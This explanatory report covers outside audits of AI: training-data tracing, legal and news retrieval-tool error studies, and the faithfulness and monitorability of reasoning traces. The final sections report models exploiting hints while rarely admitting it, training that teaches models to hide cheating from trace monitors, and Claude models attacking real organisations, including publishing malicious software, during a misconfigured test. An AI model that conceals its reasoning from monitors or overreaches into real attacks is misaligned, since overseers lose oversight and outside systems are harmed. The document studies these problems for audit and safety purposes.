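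This test works only if the planted number is random and nobody else copies it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in the page's code, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't notice. The newspaper also has to count the markers that show nothing, not just the hits. If it plants 100 markers in different articles and tests each at the 1% level, it should expect about one hit even if the vendor used none of the articles.

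Watermarks apply the same idea across a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected it when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Watermarking might suit a company that sells machine-written text, but few novelists would let software choose their words to help detect unauthorised training. Neither method helps with text published before its owner adopted the method.

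A marker that doesn't turn up proves little, because the vendor may have stripped it out or the model may not have memorised it.

### Word-for-word reproduction

If a model writes out a long passage from a book, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if a reader who had never seen the passage could guess each next word half the time, which is generous, the chance of getting 50 words in a row right would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of evidence if the passage is long and hard to predict and the auditor's question didn't reveal it. A plot summary is much weaker evidence. Writers who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

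*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests on four commercial models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3). The researchers recovered long passages, in some cases almost a whole book, but the amount varied greatly between models and some attempts failed. All four models are now old, and the results don't show how much newer ones would reproduce.

A short famous passage could have reached the training data through quotations on other websites. But if a model can reproduce most of a novel, the text must have come from one or more copies of the book. The output doesn't show whether the vendor bought the copy, scanned it or downloaded it from a pirate site, which can matter a great deal in court.

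Failing to extract a book's text from a model doesn't prove that the vendor left the book out of training. The model may have learned from the book without memorising its sentences, or a filter may have blocked the output. Books with many copies online are easier to memorise, so this method works best for famous authors. The writer of an obscure textbook may have no way to prove from the outside that a model was trained on it.

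### Searching open data

These difficulties disappear if the vendor publishes the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, does so for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released a search tool called OLMoTrace. When a user clicks on an answer, the tool takes seconds to highlight long phrases that appear word for word in the training data and show the documents that contain them. If the hospital assistant ran on such a model, a pharmacist could check whether a sentence about warfarin matched a drug leaflet or a forum post. However, a match doesn't prove that the document led to the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, and it may have taken its facts from a page that worded them differently.

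Outsiders can also find problems in an open dataset that nobody would find by questioning a model. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions, and parts of it were used to train versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known child abuse images. Child protection organisations helped to confirm more than 1,000 matches. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, took it offline and later released a cleaned version.

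The true number was probably higher, because fingerprints detect only images that somebody has already reported, and some of the links no longer worked. LAION was embarrassed because it had let people inspect its data, which shows why a vendor might prefer to keep its own closed. Companies that collected similar images from the web could have the same problem, but outsiders can't run the same check on them.

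### Inspection by court order

A copyright lawsuit can give outsiders access to training data that a vendor would never publish. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their search results. Most of the files could be recovered, but without their original names and folders, so the experts had to redo about a week's work. OpenAI blamed a change to the computers' settings that the newspaper had requested. Even if nobody acted in bad faith, an inspector who works on the vendor's machines depends on the vendor to keep the results safe.

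In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books, and the evidence showed how Anthropic had obtained books as well as what was in its training data. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

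No test on the model could have produced that evidence, because a pirated copy of a book contains the same words as a bought one. Anthropic also had to answer for pirated books that it had kept but decided not to train on, which would leave no trace in the model. That information could only come from the company's records and staff.

A court order doesn't guarantee a full answer, though. In another copyright case, Meta identified just nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A list that the vendor compiles is still self-reporting, even if lying on it is much riskier than exaggerating in a brochure. When opposing parties can search the data themselves, confidentiality orders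 usually stop them from sharing what they find, so a hospital or researcher with the same question may have to start again.

### What the data would not show

An auditor with a complete copy of the data a vendor collected still wouldn't know exactly what the model was trained on, because vendors filter the data before training to remove duplicates, spam and dangerous or illegal material. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against people using models to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a vendor has done it. But the law only requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or changed the data and why. An auditor would need to compare the data before and after filtering to find out whether the filter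 worked.

Vendors also train a model on some texts more often than others. Suppose medical text makes up 1% of a collection, and the vendor uses it ten times but everything else once. Medical text then makes up about 9% of the training text. An auditor with the files but not the training schedule would underestimate its share by a factor of nine. The European form does not require vendors to disclose the mix.

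Synthetic data, which other models have written, makes the source of a mistake harder to trace. If an older model's answers wrongly described clarithromycin as safe with warfarin, and the vendor used them to train a newer model, the newer one can learn the error even if nobody gave it the original source. On the European form, the vendor gives the name of the older model and, if that model is on the market, a link to its summary. An auditor can then examine the older model, but it may have been trained on synthetic data too.

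Auditors have the most difficulty establishing whether a document changed a particular answer. Suppose the auditor finds a web page in the training data saying that the two drugs are safe together. To test whether that page caused the hospital assistant's bad advice, somebody would have to train the model again without it, the same experiment that membership tests lack. If fifty other pages repeat the mistake, removing one will probably not change the answer, even though the pages together may well have caused it.

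## Can outsiders check the knowledge base a product answers from?

A document in a knowledge base is much easier to test than a page in the training data, because the vendor can remove the document, ask the same question again and compare the answers within minutes. But the auditor has to know which documents the product holds and which passages it used, and outsiders usually see only the answer and a few links.

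### From document to citation

Retrieval-augmented generation takes about seven steps. Someone selects the documents, and software splits them into segments of perhaps a few hundred words. It then indexes the segments so that it can search them. Many products do this with an embedding model, which turns each segment into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and retrieves the closest segments. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

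sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is a segment's vector. The result is near 1 when the vectors point in almost the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A slower program may then rank the best fifty segments more carefully and keep five. The model writes its answer from those five, and either the model or separate software adds the citations.

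Suppose the hospital assistant had also cited the hospital's antibiotic guideline when it wrongly approved clarithromycin for the patient on warfarin. The error could have occurred at any step.

| Step | Possible fault | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Nobody added the guidance on interactions, or a withdrawn guideline is still there | Dated list of documents, change log |
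| Splitting | The warning is in one segment and the drug's name in another | The stored segments |
| Indexing | A scanned page produced no searchable text | The index and its error reports |
| Retrieving | The doctor typed a brand name, and the search found only pages on dosing | The search and its results |
| Ranking | The warning came sixth, and the model gets five passages | The scores and the cut-off |
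| Writing | The model received the warning and overlooked it | The exact text sent to the model |
| Citing | The link leads to a page that doesn't support the answer | The passage behind each citation |

The first six faults can all produce the same sentence on the doctor's screen. The seventh only makes a wrong answer look checked. The faults need different remedies, since adding a missing document won't help if the search can't find it.

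An outsider can narrow the possibilities by rewording the question. If the warning appears when the doctor types "clarithromycin" instead of the brand name, the search is a likely cause of the earlier omission. But the warning may have come from the model's training, prompted by the more familiar name, so the document could still be missing from the knowledge base. An outsider would need the vendor's records to find out.

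### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, both sell AI tools that answer from their own collections of legal material. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". Neither company had published evidence for such claims when *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reported the first systematic test of these products.

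The Stanford and Yale researchers put 202 questions to three tools and to GPT-4, a general-purpose model that answered without a document search. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams, and 70 covered points of law that differ between courts or had changed. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't later select only those that made the tools look bad.

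An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and properly sourced. It counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
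| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so searching a legal database seemed to help. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it seldom gave a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates would be about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

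With 202 questions, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw. Grading adds uncertainty, because an independent grader agreed with the original label on only 85% of 48 sampled answers. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which created more chances for error. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same density of errors, roughly 26% of its answers would have contained at least one. Length could therefore account for more than half of the gap between the two products' error rates.

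Whether a citation counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. In an earlier version of the paper, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) describe asking Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It linked to a real case by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. LexisNexis could call that citation hallucination-free, since the link worked and the case existed. The researchers point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet the same standard.

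The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could make an educated guess at what caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. In one answer, it attributed a company's announcement about its own game to a court that had only described the announcement.

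The tools did not show which parts of each document the model had received. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court, the researchers couldn't tell whether the excerpt lacked the necessary information or the model had ignored it. They also noticed that Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software suppresses links to overruled cases. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers also removed the best clue that the answer was wrong.

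### The vendors reply

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Ask Practical Law AI. The company then objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, as Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports. Ask Practical Law AI searches articles by the company's lawyers rather than cases, and Thomson Reuters said it was not meant for questions about primary law. The objection was reasonable for the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but not for the false ones. The company then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

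In June, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and that only vendors know what lawyers really ask. But the error rate was also high on general research questions, and the tools did best on questions with a false premise, which are probably the least typical.

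Some of the gap between 90% and 42% must come from how each side defined accuracy. Magesh's team did not count a correct answer as accurate if it lacked a proper source, and Thomson Reuters did not explain whether it counted such answers. Even if every incomplete answer had counted as a success, Westlaw would have scored 67%. Nobody outside the company can explain the remaining gap, because its reply included neither the questions nor the grades.

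LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that "linked" meant only that a user could click through to the source. It had also released a new version in late April, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. All these results are from spring 2024 and don't show how often the current products go wrong.

### When the document's owner does the checking

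General-purpose assistants that search the web use it as a huge, constantly changing knowledge base. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the same 30 questions in 14 languages, with instructions to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

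The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini raised these averages. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so it accounts for about 18 of the 31 percentage points. Many of Gemini's answers credited a broadcaster without linking to any of that broadcaster's articles. The report suggests that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have prompted this, in which case ordinary users would see it less often.

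The broadcasters knew their own archives, an advantage the legal researchers lacked with some products. Perplexity answered that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla. RTP knew it had published articles on the subject, so either the search had failed or the assistant had no access to them. Working links helped the broadcasters find other faults. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its link led to a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them, and one of the others was about a mumps outbreak.

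Occasionally the fault is visible in the answer itself. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April. The model had the date of his death, so a missing document can't fully explain the error.

Journalists were judging how well AI companies treated the work of the journalists' own employers, some of which are in dispute with those companies. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of the media organisations suing OpenAI. The journalists may have graded strictly, particularly on sourcing, but anyone can easily confirm that a link is dead or that an article dates from 2006.

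The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among answers that its journalists graded, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. Chance is an unlikely explanation with samples of 362 and 237 answers, and the assistants improved even though the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of them.

There seems to have been no repeat in 2026. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) was still quoting the 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since run a separate test, described in its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes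 presented old information as current or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Asking daily can show when an answer changes, but not whether the cause was a new document, a new model or chance.

### Tests that a vendor can leave

A vendor's cooperation solves the access problem but can give the vendor control over whether its results are published. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, tests legal products only with the vendor's approval and lets each vendor withdraw before publication. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms wrote 200 research questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had produced them, giving 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation.

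The three legal products that stayed in the study (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT all scored between 74% and 78%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%, partly because their shorter answers left out points the graders were looking for. These scores aren't comparable with those from Magesh's study, which used different questions and gave no partial credit.

The best-known products are missing from Vals AI's study of legal research. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). In the first Vals report, eight months earlier, LexisNexis had withdrawn Lexis+ AI from every task except legal research, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vals AI then moved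 legal research into the later study, which LexisNexis didn't join. Thomson Reuters let Vals AI publish its results for four other tasks in the first report, and did well in them.

Withdrawal makes the published average too high if the worst performers leave. Suppose five products would score 60%, 70%, 75%, 77% and 78%. The average is 72%, but it rises to 75% if the weakest drops out. The remaining scores will also be slightly too high on average, because a product with an unlucky result is more likely to leave than an equally good one with a lucky result. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is a customer. The right to withdraw worries me less than it would if withdrawals were kept secret, because a buyer who knows which vendor withdrew can at least ask it for its score.

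The study also shows why a correct answer is weak evidence of a good knowledge base. ChatGPT, which searched the open web, matched the legal products' average accuracy of 80%, but the legal products scored six points higher on sources. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment, it often answered from what it had learned in training. Vals AI also told the products which jurisdiction to search, so the test did not fully measure their ability to find the right source. The evaluators had to drop one question because they discovered an error in it late in the grading, after the vendors had cut off their access.

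### Inferring the contents from outside

An auditor can still test whether a knowledge base contains a particular document without the vendor's help. This is a form of membership inference, applied to the searchable collection instead of the training data. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, explains that a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when the collection contains the text. Most of this research treats the technique as an attack, since it could reveal that a private file is in a company's collection.

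*DCMI* (2025) describes a method that needs only yes-or-no answers. The tester asks about the original text and then about a slightly altered copy, counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and subtracts the second answer from the first. A system that has the document in its knowledge base should be more sensitive to the alteration, whereas one guessing from general knowledge will often give the same answer to both. *E-MIA* (2026) turns details of the document into an exam with four types of question and adds up the marks. The questions look like ordinary comprehension questions, so the vendor is less likely to notice and block them.

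Suppose a pharmacist writes ten multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about the hospital's withdrawn guideline. Someone who guessed would get eight or more right only about once in 2,400 attempts. But the assistant may score well without the old guideline, because it learned the facts in training or found them in the new edition. The pharmacist should therefore ask about details that the new edition changed and that never appeared on the web, such as the on-call pharmacist's old extension number. If the assistant gives that number, it is almost certainly still using the old guideline or something copied from it.

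A wrong answer proves much less, because the search may have missed a document that is in the collection. The tester must also already have the document, so this method can't produce a list of what else the collection contains. Many published methods assume the tester has even more to work with. *BudgetLeak* (2025) notes that earlier studies let the tester draw on similar documents and know roughly how the system works, and it also considers a tester who has neither advantage. Vendors' terms can also be an obstacle. LexisNexis forbids automated queries, so Magesh's team pasted in every question by hand.

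A hospital that supplies some of the documents can test deletion more directly. It can add a harmless dummy page containing a random code, check that the assistant can find it, ask the vendor to delete the page, and ask the assistant for the code again a day later. If the assistant still returns the code, deletion doesn't work properly, and withdrawn guidelines may also still be in the knowledge base.

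### Inspecting the collection itself

To inspect a knowledge base properly, an auditor first needs a dated copy of it, ideally sealed so that any later change would show. Without one, the auditor may be examining different documents from the ones the product used to answer. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' responses changed even during their study. If an assistant searches the live web, the vendor would have to save a copy of each page when the assistant retrieves it.

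The auditor also needs the inclusion rules, which set out what belongs in the collection, who approves it and when it expires. A buyer who knew that Ask Practical Law AI searched only practice articles could have predicted many of its refusals. The change log shows when someone added, replaced or removed each document. The auditor should compare the log with the index, since deleting a file doesn't necessarily delete the segments the software made from it.

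Next, the auditor draws documents at random within each subject and checks whether they are current and correct. Sampling by subject matters because a large collection may contain few documents on a subject where errors are dangerous. If 300 documents drawn from the whole collection are all current, the share of outdated ones is probably below 1%. But if only 30 of them concern blood thinners, up to 10% of the documents on that subject could be outdated.

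Sampling documents from the collection can't show an auditor what is missing. To find gaps, the auditor has to start from an outside list, such as the interactions in the national drug reference, and look for each item in the collection. The auditor can also use the list to write questions with known answers, put them to the assistant, and check the retrieval logs to see which passages reached the model. A sample of real questions from the logs is also useful, because pharmacists who write test questions may use generic names where doctors type brand names.

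Here is how the results might look for 200 questions about interactions, if every answer came with a citation.

| Measure | What the auditor counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Interactions that the collection deals with | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Source correctness | Those whose document is current and correct | 181 of 190 (95%) |
| Retrieval recall | Those whose correct passage reached the model | 154 of 181 (85%) |
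| Final accuracy | Correct answers to all the questions | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Citation support | Correct answers whose cited passage supports them | 146 of 170 (86%) |

The model received the right passage for 154 questions and answered 146 of them correctly. It had no correct passage for the other 46, but it answered 24 of those correctly from its training and cited something irrelevant. The vendor could truthfully advertise 85% accuracy. Under Magesh's definition, the 30 wrong answers and the 24 with irrelevant citations would all be hallucinations, a rate of 27%. The vendor can also see from the separate measures that the search is the first thing to fix, because it lost 27 correct passages, more than the missing and faulty documents combined.

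None of this requires access to the model's parameters. The vendor may have licensed some of the documents from publishers who don't allow copying, but it can let the auditor search them on the vendor's computers. The logs are more sensitive because they contain patients' details, so an auditor might begin with the test questions, which contain none. In legal research, customers can already open most of the cases and statutes that the tools search. Vendors of these tools could remove much of the uncertainty by showing beside each answer the exact passages they gave the model.

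## Do reasoning traces show how a model reached its answer?

If the vendor displayed those passages, the hospital would know what the model had been given, but not why it approved clarithromycin for a patient on warfarin. The model's reasoning trace might explain the approval, but vendors usually show outsiders only a summary, and even the raw trace may leave out whatever determined the answer.

### Raw traces and summaries

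Companies that sell closed models hide the raw traces, as *Capable yet Parsimonious* (September 2026) noted in a study that included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has shown summaries instead since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Google and Anthropic switched to summaries in May 2025. Models with downloadable parameters, such as DeepSeek's, are the main exception, because anyone who runs one gets the raw trace.

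When OpenAI launched o1, it gave three reasons for hiding the model's reasoning traces from users: user experience, competition and its own wish to monitor the traces. The third reason has some logic. If every customer could read the traces, OpenAI would have to train the model to keep them presentable, which would make them less useful for monitoring.

Vendors worry that a rival could collect millions of traces and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that users can't see full traces as long as vendors need to prevent this. The risk of distillation is a good reason not to publish every trace, but it doesn't justify refusing a few hundred to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave raw traces to the evaluation group METR in a pilot in early 2026, according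 to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Summarising a reasoning trace can lose information beyond what the model already left out. If the raw traces mention some influence on the answer 70% of the time, and the summariser keeps 60% of those mentions, an auditor who reads the summaries will find the influence 42% of the time. In the other cases, the auditor can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

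### Asking the question twice

To measure whether a trace is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, so they usually plant the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it.

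Suppose a researcher does this with 500 questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 150 of them. The other 350 don't count, because the hint had no visible effect. If 60 of the 150 traces mention the professor, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

The hint may not have caused all of the switches, since any extra sentence in a question can change the answer of a model that is unsure. If 15 of the 150 switches happened that way, and their traces rightly didn't mention the professor, the rate should be 60 out of 135, or 44%. The researcher can estimate how many switches the hint didn't cause by adding an irrelevant sentence instead and counting how often the model moves to the same option.

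Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Young then repeated the test with 12 models whose parameters are public, asking each one 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints consisted of added text, and in about a third of the runs that used them (10,276), the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. The hint was acknowledged in 69.7% of the traces from those 10,276 runs. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

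DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double its earlier result, so neither percentage is a fixed property of the model. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: the hints were more explicit than Chen's, the grader was more generous, and the company hosting the model may have updated it.

Results depend heavily on the grader. Young graded the same traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. In the second, a keyword search accepted any trace that contained words such as "professor said", and three other models judged the rest.

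| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

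The expert's opinion moves from the second-lowest rate to the highest. A trace can mention the professor, then argue for the professor's answer on other grounds. The keyword search counts that trace, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh out of 12 by the first method and top by the second. A passing mention is enough for an auditor who only wants to know what to investigate, but it doesn't establish why the model answered as it did.

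Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young sees this as a sign that models suppress the information. But the models may have left out the hint simply because the instructions asked for a choice between four options, which calls for only a short reply. Either way, the hospital's doctors, who see only the answer, would miss most of what the raw traces contain.

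### What the hint test leaves out

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that the hint test usually plants one known cue and measures one behaviour chosen in advance. Results for one kind of cue may not hold for another. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek R1. They found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a test that used only harmful hints would have made its traces look almost perfect.

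Traces can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a pharmacist asks the hospital assistant whether drug A interacts with warfarin more strongly than drug B, and in a separate conversation whether B interacts more strongly than A. If it answers yes both times, with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is wrong. One such pair might be a mistake. But if the assistant does this with 18 out of 20 pairs of drugs, it probably has a tendency to say yes that doesn't appear in any of its arguments. The study found that reasoning models did better than older ones but were still not entirely faithful.

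A pharmacist can run this check through a chat window, using only the traces shown on the screen. But it works only for questions with a natural opposite, and it can't show what did produce the answer.

### When a model needs its working

A model can adopt a hint without writing anything down, because it doesn't have to work anything out to copy an answer. But a model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so on a problem with many steps it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

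Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for reading traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose about 40 authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument, today's models reason in ordinary language, so people can watch the traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. On a sufficiently hard task, the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model can't easily leave out the important steps.

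So traces can still be useful even if a model scores 25% on the hint test. Suppose the hospital assistant calculates a dose from a patient's weight, age and blood results. Its trace estimates the patient's kidney function at 42 millilitres a minute, then uses that figure to reduce the dose. An auditor who can edit the trace changes 42 to 90 and lets the model continue. If the dose goes up, the model was using the figure to calculate it, whereas an unchanged dose means the model got it some other way.

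Lanham and colleagues ran such experiments on earlier Claude models, cutting traces short and inserting mistakes. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied considerably by task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later evidence that some traces are "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing after it has settled on its answer. If an auditor can delete the last two-thirds of a trace without changing the answer, that part doesn't show how the model reached it.

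A trace can also be useful without being a complete explanation. If an agent writes that it will delete a log file, a monitor can stop it, even if the trace never gives the reason. Researchers call this monitorability, and some prefer it to faithfulness as a goal because a monitor only has to predict what the model will do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two easy-to-apply measures, which any capable language model can grade. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. High scores on both don't rule out rationalisation, because a model could choose its answer first and then write a clear and complete argument for it.

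The argument from necessity also gets weaker as models improve, because they can solve more problems without writing anything down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) says recent models' ability to do this already casts doubt on the future of monitoring traces. An auditor can check how much a particular product depends on its trace by making the model answer immediately. If the hospital assistant gets 87% of dosing questions right with a trace and 20% without, it needs the trace for most of them, but if it still gets 85% right without one, the trace may contribute little to its answers.

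*Monitorability Is Trainable* found that models can be trained to write traces that reveal more about their behaviour. This worked in several settings, including on models whose traces had become less informative, and the traces also became more faithful. Nobody yet knows whether the gains survive further training or hold when a model is trying to avoid detection.

### When training reaches the trace

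Training can also have the opposite effect. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose the grader can see the trace and lowers the score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the score doesn't show which it did. Developers therefore try to keep the grader from seeing traces.

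Anthropic has repeatedly trained against its models' reasoning traces by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an early error that exposed a small number of traces near the end of training Claude Opus 4.6. A second error went unnoticed for longer and affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the second error in April in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and put the share of exposed traces at about 8% for Mythos Preview.

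The company's August 2026 risk report, which thezvi quotes, covers more models and estimates the share of training episodes in which the trace leaked into the reward calculation.

| Model | Episodes with a leaked trace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Mowshowitz treats these as minimum figures because Anthropic says it once thought it had removed almost all the leaks, then found more. It's hard to say how much harm the leaks did. A leak of 2.7% would be 27,000 episodes in a million, which is plenty for a model to learn a habit from, but the traces may have had little effect on the scores given by a grader that could see them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believes the leaks made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor in a test where a model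 pursues a hidden task and a monitor tries to catch it. The company found no evidence that the traces had become less faithful.

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't guarantee that the trace is faithful either. Young also reports that Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting where exploiting hints earned a higher reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

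A trace that became less candid in training can look just like one that was candid all along, so an auditor can't detect the change by reading the finished traces. The auditor has to ask for the training records, which should show what each grader could see. How the vendor uses its monitoring also matters. If it trains the model against every bad thought its monitors catch, it puts the same pressure on the traces to become less candid, though more slowly.

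### A claim that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. Anthropic wrote that the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation, and based this on their reasoning traces, which repeatedly referred to one.

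In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the result of each action without the rest of the transcript, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions.

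Anthropic then went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of traces that mentioned that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with the attack about 45% of the time, as before. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

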